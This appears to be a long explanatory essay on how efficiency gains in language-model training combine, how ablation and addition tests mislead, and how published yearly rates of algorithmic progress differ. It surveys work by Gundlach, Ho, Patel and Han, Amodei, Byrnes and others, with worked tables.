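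Small interactions between two changes, A and B, are hard to measure because the estimate combines the random error of four runs. The interaction is the benefit of B with A minus the benefit of B without A, and each benefit is the difference between two runs. If the error of a single run is σ, the error of the interaction is 2σ, compared with 1.4σ for the gain from one change.

Different starting parameter values can also make two changes appear to interact when they don't. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing the architecture seemed to alter the benefit of a data treatment. Both architectures used the same random seed, but their programs drew random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 parameter arrays they shared began with different values. Copying the starting values from one architecture to the other changed the estimated interaction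 from −0.69 to +0.07, with an interval that included zero.

### Removing parts from a finished recipe

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each component by putting older components back into a modern transformer one at a time. Multiplying those gains predicts a 3.55x gain for all four components together, but the fitted frontiers gave 1.33x.

They explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing each old part this way would overestimate how much each new part had contributed. As an example from machine learning, they note that the optimizer Adam makes transformers more efficient, yet most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

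The next table shows three invented pairs of changes. Each change gives a 2x gain when added alone to the old recipe, but the pairs differ in their combined gain. When a change's gain is measured by removing it from the recipe that has both, the result is the combined gain divided by the gain of the change that stays.

| How the changes relate | Both together | Product of the gains from adding each | Product of the gains from removing each |
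|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4x | 4x | 4x |
| Suited to each other | 6x | 4x | 9x |
| Doing the same job | 3x | 4x | 2.25x |

When changes help one another, removal tests overstate the total gain and addition tests understate it. The reverse is true when changes do the same job. The shortfall that Gundlach and colleagues found is therefore what one would expect from components that help one another, and it is not evidence that gains measured by adding methods to an old baseline will shrink when a developer combines them.

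The size of the shortfall is also doubtful, because the combined gain measured on individual training curves was 2.7x, much closer to 3.55x. If the components interact only in pairs, the product of the gains from adding each one alone to the old recipe equals the square of the combined gain divided by the product of the removal gains. A combined gain of 1.33x makes that product 0.5x, which would mean that adding each component alone made the old transformer worse on balance. Using 2.7x instead gives about 2x, which is more plausible because researchers have found clear gains from adding some of these components alone.

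The team's other comparison adds little independent evidence, because its shortfall comes from the same four components. The team predicted a gain of 21.7x from the LSTM to the modern transformer and measured 7.9x. Dividing out the gain from the early to the modern transformer (3.55x predicted, 1.33x measured) leaves nearly equal gains for the step from the LSTM to the early transformer, about 6.1x predicted and 5.9x measured.

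Gundlach and colleagues account for interactions between gains in their historical totals, but only for the components they tested. To get their small-scale total of 75.8x, they multiply the measured 7.9x by literature estimates of 2x for mixture-of-experts, 3x for data and 1.6x for tokenizers, as if those three gains were fully independent.

### Adding parts to an old one

Sanderson and colleagues added three techniques to small GPT-2-style models, separately and together. They counted the training steps each version needed to reach the baseline's final loss.

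| Model | Layer normalization | Rotary encoding | FlashAttention | Product | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 1.84x | 1.87x | 1.06x | 3.65x | 3.48x |
| 110 million parameters | 1.42x | 1.35x | 1.00x | 1.92x | 1.80x |

The combined gains are 5 and 6 percent below the product of the separate gains. FlashAttention gives an idea of the noise, because it makes each step faster but should not change the number of steps. Its apparent gain of 6 percent in the smaller model is as large as either shortfall. Multiplying the separate gains therefore works well for these techniques at this size.

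The three techniques lowered the larger model's final loss by 0.044, 0.144 and 0.010 separately, or 0.198 in total, but by 0.255 together. Sanderson and colleagues conclude from the combination's strong result that the techniques may reinforce each other. Their step counts don't show this, because rotary encoding gained most of its advantage late in training, after the model had passed the target loss. The same runs can therefore suggest that the techniques reinforce each other or that they overlap slightly, depending on whether researchers compare final losses or steps to the target loss.

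Cooperation also appears in *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026), which added four changes to a model with 70 million parameters. Separately, the changes lowered training loss by 0.020, 0.013, 0.012 and 0.002, a total of 0.047. Together they lowered it by 0.053, but the extra 0.006 is too small to rely on. All four separate comparisons use the same baseline run, so an error in that run has three times its normal effect on the estimated interaction. If single runs varied by 0.0036, as they did in a similar experiment on small models, the interaction would be uncertain by about 0.013.

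Overlap is easiest to find when researchers know what each part does. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) added Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens, to three architectures that replace ordinary attention with a running memory that needs less compute. The paper predicted that the layers would help most in architectures that did the least of this mixing themselves. At every size, GDN2 gained about half as much as GLA5, and Mamba2 gained the least. A team that tested Canon layers only on GLA5 would report a gain that Mamba2 users would mostly not get.

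### Five changes in balanced combinations

The most careful test so far is by Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, and it includes mixture-of-experts. It crosses five changes to a small transformer:

- mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token uses 3 of 32 routed experts and one shared expert
- the Muon optimizer in place of AdamW
- a hybrid design that replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, another running-memory method
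- extra normalization
- a gate on the output of attention, paid for with narrower feed-forward layers

Five changes, each on or off, give 32 combinations. Sengupta trained half of them, chosen so that each change is on in half the runs and the four on/off settings of each pair appear equally often, and repeated every run with a second seed. The models had about 51 million active parameters and trained on 300 million tokens. Mixture-of-experts reduced loss by 0.098 on average, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalization by 0.019. The gate had no clear effect.

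These gains mostly add up, but several interactions appeared with both seeds. Mixture-of-experts lowered the loss by about 0.108 with Muon and 0.089 without it, so the two together gain more than the sum of their separate gains. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and 0.038 with it, so the hybrid removed more than a third of Muon's benefit.

The losses can be roughly converted to compute using the loss floor and exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted with the same tokenizer on different text. Averaged over the other changes, mixture-of-experts alone gives a compute gain of about 1.65x and Muon alone about 1.26x. Multiplying these predicts 2.1x for the pair, slightly less than the 2.3x calculated from the measured losses. This is one of the few tests of whether the mixture-of-experts gain multiplies with another gain.

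The gate shows why a good result on the old baseline is not enough. Added alone, it lowered the loss by 0.019, as much as the extra normalization did on average, but the gate's benefit disappeared when averaged across the combinations. Testing only the gate would have shown a real gain that most users of the other changes would not get.

Because Sengupta trained only half the combinations, the interaction between mixture-of-experts and Muon cannot be separated from a joint effect of the other three changes. Sengupta also chose one peak learning rate for each optimizer and did not tune each architecture, so some apparent interactions may come from settings that suited one combination better than another. The mixture-of-experts models stored three times as many parameters as the others, and all the models were tiny.

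### Crossing data with model recipes

Patel and Han asked whether better data and better models give independent gains. They chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and include changes to the optimizer, position encoding, normalization and activation function. The text collections run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

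They trained the models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they varied model size and used the loss on held-out text from the model's own collection to find the best balance of parameters and tokens. They searched for good learning rates at several model sizes and amounts of text, except for OLMo-2, whose developers had published suitable values. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. The final score was the average on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

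At 10^19 FLOP, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0x for data and 3.7x for model recipes. To test independence, Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a simple formula:

score = average + effect of the model recipe + effect of the data

This formula explains 88 percent of the variance in the scores. The other 12 percent includes interactions and noise, and the paper concludes that the gains are mostly independent.

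The joint measurement suggests that the separate gains don't fully multiply. Moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest of both improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, while the product of the separate gains is 44x. The stated range for the joint rate, 1.49x to 1.65x a year, gives 11x to 20x over six years. Even the low ends of the ranges for the separate rates multiply to 26x, so the stated errors don't explain the gap.

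Both findings can be true, because gains that add in benchmark points multiply in compute only if the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In the invented example below, new data and a new model recipe each add 4 points at every budget, with no interaction between them. The old method's score rises more slowly as compute grows.

| Training compute | Old recipe and data | One change | Both changes |
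|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 30 | 34 | 38 |
| 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP | 34 | 38 | 42 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 38 | 42 | 46 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 42 | 46 | 50 |

The old method scores 42 at 10^19 FLOP. Either change alone reaches 42 at 10^18 FLOP, a gain of 10x. Both together reach it at 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP, a gain of 32x rather than the 100x expected if the gains multiplied. If the curve became steeper with compute, the combined gain would exceed the product of the separate gains.

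A real overlap between the gains from better data and better recipes could also explain the gap, and a fit of 88 percent doesn't rule it out. Suppose four models score 40 with neither change, 42 with the new recipe, 48 with the new data and 48 with both. The new recipe adds nothing once the data are good, yet the additive formula explains 98 percent of the variance, because nearly all of the variance comes from the data. Data also had the larger effect in the real experiment, so a high percentage is weak evidence that the smaller gain from recipes remains when the data improve.

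The noise makes it harder to tell these explanations apart. Each of the 49 combinations was run only once, while the curves behind the compute gains used at least three seeds per point. Some results look odd. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2 at 10^19 FLOP, although it had done better at smaller budgets. Models trained on the Pile, which contains many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little on these benchmarks. The GPT-3 recipe became unstable when trained on the Pile. Patel and Han add that they could not tune every setting, so the uncertainty in the model gains is larger than the error bars show.

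A developer who replaced both the 2019 recipe and the 2019 data would save about 15x at this scale, whatever the reason for the gap between that and the 44x figure, which nobody measured. The same caution applies to larger models, where Patel and Han expect recipes to matter mainly by making big runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable.

### What stacked recipes show

Some projects have combined dozens of changes. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a small GPT-2-style model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. The average record cut the previous time by less than 5 percent.

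Many small gains can thus build up to a large one. But each new record has to beat the previous best, so the contest measures every change on top of all the earlier ones, and the steps multiply by definition. Participants discard changes that overlap with what the recipe already does, and the list of records leaves out failed attempts. The 31x gain therefore can't show whether gains that different papers measured on their own baselines would multiply.

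It also can't show how much each part contributes to the finished recipe. METR attributes 6.7x to ideas imported from elsewhere, 3.0x to adapted ideas and 1.6x to new inventions. Those factors depend on the order in which the ideas were added, because the first of two overlapping changes got most of the credit. Some parts may do nothing. Station, an AI agent that contributed a curriculum of short sequences to one record, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one setting for months.

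The combined gain seems to carry over to somewhat larger models. Hans Gundlach, who led the study of component gains, analysed the contest in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Most of the progress in a parallel contest for models with 350 million parameters came in a single step, when participants scaled up the recipe from the small contest. The gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. He estimates that nearly all the speedup came from using fewer FLOP and that other improvements contributed only about 1.1x.

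The contest keeps the dataset fixed, so Gundlach accounts for data by multiplying the roughly 30x by another 10x, an estimate from attempts to match GPT-2's score on one benchmark with better text. He considers the resulting 300x hard to interpret. Multiplying the two also assumes that the data gain would be as large with the speedrun recipe. Patel and Han found a gap between 15x and 44x, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

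Totals measured in money combine even more factors. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who beat GPT-2's benchmark score for about $73 with his nanochat recipe. The original cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, about 600 times as much. Gundlach estimates that the price of a given amount of peak computing power fell about elevenfold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing the 600x saving by 11 leaves somewhat more than 50x for better text, software, architecture and training methods together, and we can't tell from that total how they interact.

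### Mixture-of-experts, tokenizers and curricula together

Testing every combination of the three techniques requires eight versions of a model. With three compute budgets and three seeds, that makes 72 runs, before any tuning. Researchers would have to compare the models in bits per byte or benchmark scores, because per-token loss isn't comparable across tokenizers. They would also have to choose a learning-rate schedule for each version, because the best schedule can depend on the curriculum.

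Until someone does this, the separate results give some reasons to expect the gains to overlap, especially where text is scarce. Mixture-of-experts models do best with more training tokens than dense models, and longer tokens let a model cover more text with the same compute. Both gains are easier to get when there is plenty of new text. Strict data selection leaves less new text, so a developer who combines all three methods may have to repeat documents or give up part of a gain.

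Data selection may also serve some of the same purposes as the other techniques. Saving the best text for the end of training should help less after a strict filter has removed most of the poor text. Mohri and colleagues found that larger dense models need filtering less. If the extra stored parameters of a mixture-of-experts model have the same effect, filtering will save less compute there too.

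A larger vocabulary could increase total computation by a larger percentage in a mixture-of-experts model, because the experts reduce the arithmetic in the rest of the model but not in the output layer. We can't tell from any of these arguments how large an interaction is, and interactions can also be favourable, as with mixture-of-experts and Muon.

For planning, calculate a range for the combined gain. Suppose mixture-of-experts gives 2x, a curriculum 1.2x and a tokenizer 1.1x, all at the same budget and against the same baseline. If the gains are fully independent, they multiply to 2.64x. For partial independence, assume each of the two smaller gains shrinks to its square root, which gives about 2.3x. With no independence, only the largest gain counts, so the total is 2x.

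| Assumption | 2x, 1.2x and 1.1x | Compute to match an old run of 10^22 FLOP | Three gains of 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 2.64x | 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 8x |
| Partial independence | 2.30x | 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 4x |
| No independence | 2.00x | 5.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 2x |

When one gain is much larger than the others, assuming that the gains are independent changes the total by only about a third. It is then far more important to find out whether mixture-of-experts saves 2x or 7x in the planned design than to test how it combines with the other methods. With three gains of 2x, the same assumption changes the total fourfold.

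The result can also fall below 2x if the changes conflict. For example, when maths text was placed late in training, the best learning-rate decay was shorter for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense one. A team that used both techniques with the dense model's schedule could lose the curriculum's gain and some of the gain from mixture-of-experts.

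## How to read yearly rates of algorithmic progress

Language-model training can become three times more efficient every year through small improvements, since six independent gains of 1.2x multiply to about 3x. A method that saves more at larger scales also raises the measured rate each year as training compute grows, even without any new invention. Published central estimates range from about 1.3x to 20x a year, partly because only some include better data, cheaper hardware or post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant).

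Researchers often give the rate as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a given result falls by half. With a halving time of h months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year, so 8 months corresponds to 2.8x a year.

### The 8-month halving time

The usual reference for a threefold rate is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well the models predict text from Wikipedia and Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training tokens count for more each year:

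L = A / (N × e^(n×t))^α + B / (D × e^(d×t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the rates at which algorithms make better use of parameters and text. The fitted values of n and d are those that best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones of the same size. Because compute is 6ND, the two improvements multiply. Suppose a parameter becomes twice as effective every 24 months and a token twice as effective every 12. After 24 months the combined gain is 2 × 4 = 8x, which is a doubling every 8 months.

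Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. This is equivalent to a yearly reduction in compute of between 1.5x and 64x. The interval is wider than the 5 to 14 months in their preprint because they updated their data.

The 22,000x total comes from extending this trend over nine years. Ho and colleagues give the period as 2014 to 2023, although Gundlach and colleagues give it as 2012 to 2023. The total is very sensitive to the halving time. A halving time of 7.5 months, the median across all the versions of the formula they tried, gives about 22,000x, while 8 months gives about 12,000x and 22 months gives only 30x. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and say they never observed a gain of even 10,000x in their data.

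Compute budgets also grew over time, which makes the effects of date and compute hard to separate. In the preprint, the transformer's estimated advantage was 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 46x, and the fitted formula hardly let it vary with scale. If the advantage grows with compute, much of that growth will appear in a fit like this as progress over time. The team also tried formulas whose exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well as the preferred one. The data therefore can't show whether algorithms improved steadily or a few changes became more effective as budgets grew.

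### When better laboratories choose different budgets

The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the estimate, because laboratories decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. He simplifies the problem by considering only the amount of training text:

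ln L = constant − β × ln D − g × t − β × ε

In this formula, ε measures how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that year, and g is the yearly improvement. The rate of progress is g/β. Nobody can observe ε, so when it is correlated with the amount of text, the estimated effect of text includes part of the effect of ε.

If laboratories with better methods also use more text, the fit overestimates β and underestimates progress. The errors reverse if laboratories with better methods use less text because they can lead the market without collecting more. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible and simulated them with the dataset sizes and dates from the study by Ho and colleagues. When true progress was 45 percent a year, the fit estimated 16.5 percent with a correlation of 0.5 between text and hidden quality, and 93 percent with a correlation of −0.5. He warns that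 these estimates depend heavily on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

He compares values of β for a hint about the real direction. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If g is right and β is nine times too low, the estimated rate is nine times too high. The correction applies to the logarithm of the yearly gain, so progress of 2.8x a year would become 1.12x, and the 22,000x total would become about 3x.

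The ninefold figure is probably much too large. Ho and colleagues mostly fitted formulas without a loss floor, which makes exponents smaller. For example, the exponent for text in the Chinchilla formula is 0.28, but for a model with 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, 1 percent more text lowers the total loss by only 0.03 percent. Leaving out the floor shrinks both g and β, so it need not change their ratio, and Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor made little difference to the halving time. Whitfill calls his comparison a first pass and says that many other differences could explain the gap. His general objection still applies to nearly every estimate based on released models. Avoiding the bias requires experiments, or differences in compute that are unrelated to the quality of a laboratory's methods.

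### Rebuilding the total from known changes

Gundlach and colleagues approached the same history by multiplying the gains from known changes. Their total is 3,360x by 2023, or 2.1x a year:

- 352x from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7x from Chinchilla's balance of model size and data
- 2.6x from everything else they counted, including 2x for mixture-of-experts

On a log scale, the transformer and Chinchilla's balance of model size and data account for 88 percent of the total gain. The other 2.6x is only 9 percent a year over eleven years. On this account, individual gains are modest, and the yearly rate is high mainly because compute budgets grew. The team suggests that a developer who stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have gained perhaps 20x over the decade, less than the 32x from chips that doubled in performance every two years.

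*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of how growing compute budgets can look like better algorithms. Researchers usually divide capability by training compute and treat the result as the quality of the algorithms. Suppose capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and compute. While algorithm quality exceeds compute, capability equals compute squared, so dividing by compute leaves compute. If budgets quadruple every year, measured algorithmic progress is 4x a year even if nobody improves an algorithm. The paper considers the case against the usual method conclusive, which is too strong for results that depend on extrapolating from models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

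The reconstructed total is 3,360x, and 22,000x is 6.5 times that. Better data and tokenizers could explain much of the gap, since the literature figures that the team left out, 3x and 1.68x, multiply to 5x. But Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed text, and most of the evidence for data gains comes from benchmark scores. The gap also depends on the dates, because eleven years of progress at 2.8x a year would give about 93,000x, or 28 times the reconstructed total. Modest changes in the fitted exponents could shift the reconstructed total by about 6.5x, so the 6.5x gap is weak evidence that the team overlooked an important invention.

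### Compute multipliers inside a company

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a faster rate in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). His team estimated progress at 1.68x a year in 2020, and he guesses that the rate is now about 4x. He uses the term "compute multiplier" for any improvement that reduces the cost of reaching a given level of performance. He writes that every leading AI company regularly finds many such multipliers, often around 1.2x, sometimes around 2x and very occasionally around 10x.

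Gains of these sizes can easily produce such a rate. One gain of 2x and four of 1.2x multiply to 4.1x. Published tests of optimizers, data filters and mixture-of-experts models have found gains between about 1.1x and 7x, so a company that finds several a year doesn't need an extraordinary one to reach that rate. Amodei can see unpublished results. He also points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price.

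That price comparison is about running models, so it supports a rate for training only indirectly. Amodei doesn't list the multipliers behind his guess, and a fast trend supports his essay's argument that DeepSeek's low training cost was not a surprise. The 4x also seems to be broader than a compute-equivalent gain, because he treats new chips as another way of shifting the cost curve and says the earlier 1.68x left out hardware and efficiency.

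### The case for less than tenfold since 2018

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that learning algorithms have improved far more slowly than 4x a year, a rate that would have made training 16,000 times more efficient over seven years of work on transformers. He estimates a gain of less than 10x since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer itself and Chinchilla's balance between model size and training data. He allows up to 3x for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5x for tokenizers and several components combined, and 2x for newer methods such as Muon.

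His estimate leaves out better data, as well as methods that let models handle long texts without running out of memory, which he considers important but can't quantify. He says he has never trained a language model, and his figures are rough judgements based largely on the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company has 100 chips running at 60 percent of their peak speed. It buys 100 more, and the extra communication between chips slows all 200 to 40 percent. Its engineers then restore the speed to 60 percent. The company now has twice its original computing power, but multiplying the doubled number of chips by the engineers' 1.5x improvement gives 3x. The same double counting can happen when engineers adapt training to a new chip's faster, less precise arithmetic.

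This is a good reason not to multiply Amodei's 4x by the growth in computing power. The 4x could still be right as an estimate of falling costs, because he says it includes hardware.

Readers of the post raised other objections:

- Amodei gave 4x as the current rate, not as an average over seven years. Byrnes changed his wording but doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements left to find. The reader replied that many more researchers may now be working on the problem.
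- Gundlach and colleagues tested only a few methods, while a commenter claimed that the field had produced more than 40. A member of the research team confirmed that the study ends in mid-2023 and deliberately leaves out Muon, long-context methods and reinforcement learning. Its low totals are therefore weak evidence about later progress, but a list of untested methods doesn't establish a large gain either.
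- The experiments may be too small to detect gains that appear at larger scale. Byrnes had already allowed for some inaccuracy, but his estimate would be much too low if many recent methods work mainly in large models.
- Large training runs from 2019 to 2025 reached between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' peak speed, with no steady rise. The commenter who collected these figures was objecting to an earlier estimate of up to 20x from faster code. Byrnes used them in his revision because they suggest that much of this work only prevents larger clusters from slowing down.

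The same commenter pointed out that Gopher, which DeepMind released in 2021, reached the same HellaSwag scores as two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter saw no published algorithm that obviously explained the difference. Byrnes suspects the data, because Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the cause, the comparison suggests that laboratories can differ by more than several years of average progress, so the assumption that Whitfill criticised is a serious weakness.

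### Where nanochat's 600x saving came from

Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, which matched GPT-2's benchmark score seven years later at about a 600th of the cost. He guesses how the 600x saving splits by source, choosing factors that multiply to the known total. The running totals below show how the yearly rate changes as more sources of savings are included.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Running total | Total as a yearly rate |
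|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | 5x | 5x | 1.3x |
| Better data | 8x | 40x | 1.7x |
| Faster code and other optimizations | 2.5x | 100x | 1.9x |
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 600x | 2.5x |

Only the hardware figure comes from a published trend, a 30 percent yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. Using Gundlach's elevenfold estimate would leave about 55x for the other three sources instead of 100x.

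The large share for data is plausible because nanochat trained on FineWeb-Edu and the benchmark tests reasoning and knowledge. A comparison based on loss would probably attribute less of the gain to data. The 1.7x rate for algorithms and data is close to the 1.57x a year that Patel and Han measured for the two together, but Byrnes's factors are too uncertain for the similarity to confirm his split.

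### Why benchmark estimates reach 10x

In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. Unlike his 2024 study, this guess includes post-training. The studies he surveyed mostly compare released models on benchmarks, and their central estimates range from 3x to 20x a year. He also cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, brought a gain of about 10x on some science and maths tests.

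One common method compares models that reach the same score and measures how quickly the compute they need falls over time. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Even the direct estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* range from 2x to 400x a year.

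The yearly rate also depends on the chosen score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports a halving time of 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy on an image-recognition test and 0.67 months for 88 percent, which are yearly gains of about 3x and 250,000x. The second rate is probably so high because only a few models, all of them recent, could reach 88 percent.

Ho finds his own 10x-a-year figure hard to explain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a nearly million-fold gain, yet their designs are not that different. He attributes much of the progress to better data and to gains that grow with scale.

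Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also inflate the rate. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, an older language model, with 3 percent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. A company building the most capable model so far can't get this saving because it has no stronger model to copy. Ho's 10x is therefore more useful for estimating how quickly others can match an existing model than for estimating how much compute the next record-setting model will need.

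### What each rate counts

Prices for running models give another rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5x to 10x a year. According to Byrnes, the paper estimated that about 3x a year remained after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. He attributes most of that 3x to distillation from ever-better large models.

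| Estimate | Yearly rate | Metric | Period | Better data | Cheaper or faster hardware | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8x | Compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | Yes, if it lowers loss on the test text | No | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction | 2.1x | Compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | No | No | No |
| Amodei | About 4x | Cost of a given performance | Around 2025 | Not stated | Apparently yes | No, treated separately |
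| Byrnes, learning algorithms | About 1.3x | Judgement of training efficiency | 2018–2026 | No | No | No |
| Nanochat against GPT-2 | 2.5x | Cost of a given benchmark score | 2019–2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10x | Compute for a given capability | Around 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | 5x to 10x | Price of running a model at a given score | Recent years | Yes | Yes | Yes |

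Several of these figures are close, but as Byrnes points out, their agreement is not independent evidence for a single rate, because they measure different things. Ho's 2024 study, which measures loss on fixed text, gives a halving time of 8 months. Amodei's guess about training costs implies 6 months, and the adjusted price trend, which tracks running costs, implies about 7.5.

The right rate for a forecast depends on what the forecast already includes. If it includes the FLOP that new chips will supply, for example, using Amodei's 4x would probably count the hardware improvement twice.

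## How to project gains over many generations

Small gains add up to a large one only if new ones keep being found. Mixture-of-experts, tokenizers, data ordering and data selection each seem to have limited room for improvement, so a long projection depends mainly on methods nobody has invented yet. If AI systems take over the search for such methods, progress might become self-accelerating or fade out, and current estimates are consistent with either. The evidence from 2026 does not show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

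### The arithmetic of repeated gains

Thirteen independent gains of 1.2x are enough to pass 10x, because 1.2^13 is about 10.7. Passing 10x takes 25 gains of 1.1x, or four of 2x. If the gains never shrink, their product grows without limit as more are added.

Suppose instead that the first gain is 2x and that each later gain has a logarithm 80 percent as large as the one before. The second gain is then 2^0.8, or 1.74x, the third is 1.56x and the fourth is 1.43x. The exponents form a geometric series:

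1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

The total therefore approaches 2^5, or 32x, and never passes it.

| Number of gains | Constant gains of 1.2x | Gains that start at 2x and shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5x | 10x |
| 10 | 6.2x | 22x |
| 13 | 10.7x | 26x |
| 20 | 38x | 31x |
| 30 | 237x | 32x |

The shrinking series stays ahead until the nineteenth gain, so a short record of large gains is a poor guide to the long run. The limit depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. If the logarithm of each gain is 70 percent of the previous one, the total approaches 10x, and at 90 percent it approaches 1,024x.

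Gains can also shrink while their product grows without limit. If the nth gain is 2^(1/n), the gains are 2x, 1.41x, 1.26x and so on, and it takes 83 of them for the product to pass 32x. To project far ahead, a forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly gains shrink and how much work it takes to find each one.

### How far each technique can still go

The ceilings in this part are inferences, because the experiments behind them each tested a single generation of models and did not follow a technique as it was repeatedly improved.

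A developer can improve a mixture-of-experts model again by adding experts without changing how many each token uses. The next table applies the formula from Tian and colleagues at 10^22 FLOP and a granularity of 12, with four times as many experts at each step.

| Share of experts active | Predicted gain over a dense model | Gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 7.2x | – |
| 0.78% | 11.2x | 1.55x |
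| 0.19% | 13.4x | 1.20x |
| 0.05% | 14.2x | 1.06x |

The three steps together save a factor of two and require 64 times as many stored experts. Memory would probably stop most developers well before the last row, and sparser models also need more text. The last two rows are outside the range that Tian and colleagues tested. By their formula, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise the maximum gain from 14x to about 27x.

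Tokenizers have less room to improve. Ordinary tokens are already nearly as long as the average English word, and in the experiments by Limisiewicz and colleagues, shorter tokens worked better at larger training budgets. Developers therefore can't keep making gains by compressing text further. A further saving of 2x on English seems unlikely without a different way of feeding text to the model, though languages that current tokenizers handle badly could gain more.

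A fixed collection of text has some best order for a given model and learning-rate schedule, and no reordering can improve on it. Nobody knows how close current practice is to that order. When the text or the schedule changes, the best order may change too, and developers will then have to search again, possibly just to keep the saving they already had.

Data selection has a similar limit, because a filter can at most remove all the data that doesn't help. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, while the supply of post-training data may be easier to expand. A strict filter also leaves too little text for the largest training runs, so further progress will depend more and more on new text and tasks that people or AI systems create.

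Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the limits of created data. Developers have so far improved their data largely by drawing on what people already know, for example by paying experts to record how they solve a problem. Once models surpass the experts, AI systems will have to construct better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. A model can also produce a better example by thinking for longer.

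The same essay argues that the extra difficulty would slow progress, but that progress would still accelerate. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so the intervals still shrink. But this depends on the delay staying proportional. If the multiplier instead grew by a third at each step, from 1.5 to 2 to about 2.7, every interval would be 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

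When a gain affects only one part of training, the compute used by the rest limits the overall saving. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together. If each takes half the compute, making one of them ten times more efficient cuts the total to 55 percent, a gain of 1.8x. Even eliminating that process's compute entirely would give only 2x. Progress can therefore come in spurts, as one part improves rapidly until the neglected part accounts for most of the compute.

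### Three views of future gains

The most optimistic view is that researchers will keep inventing new techniques. The ceilings above apply to single techniques, and researchers can move to a new one when gains from an old one level off. Amodei's account of AI companies regularly finding new gains fits this view.

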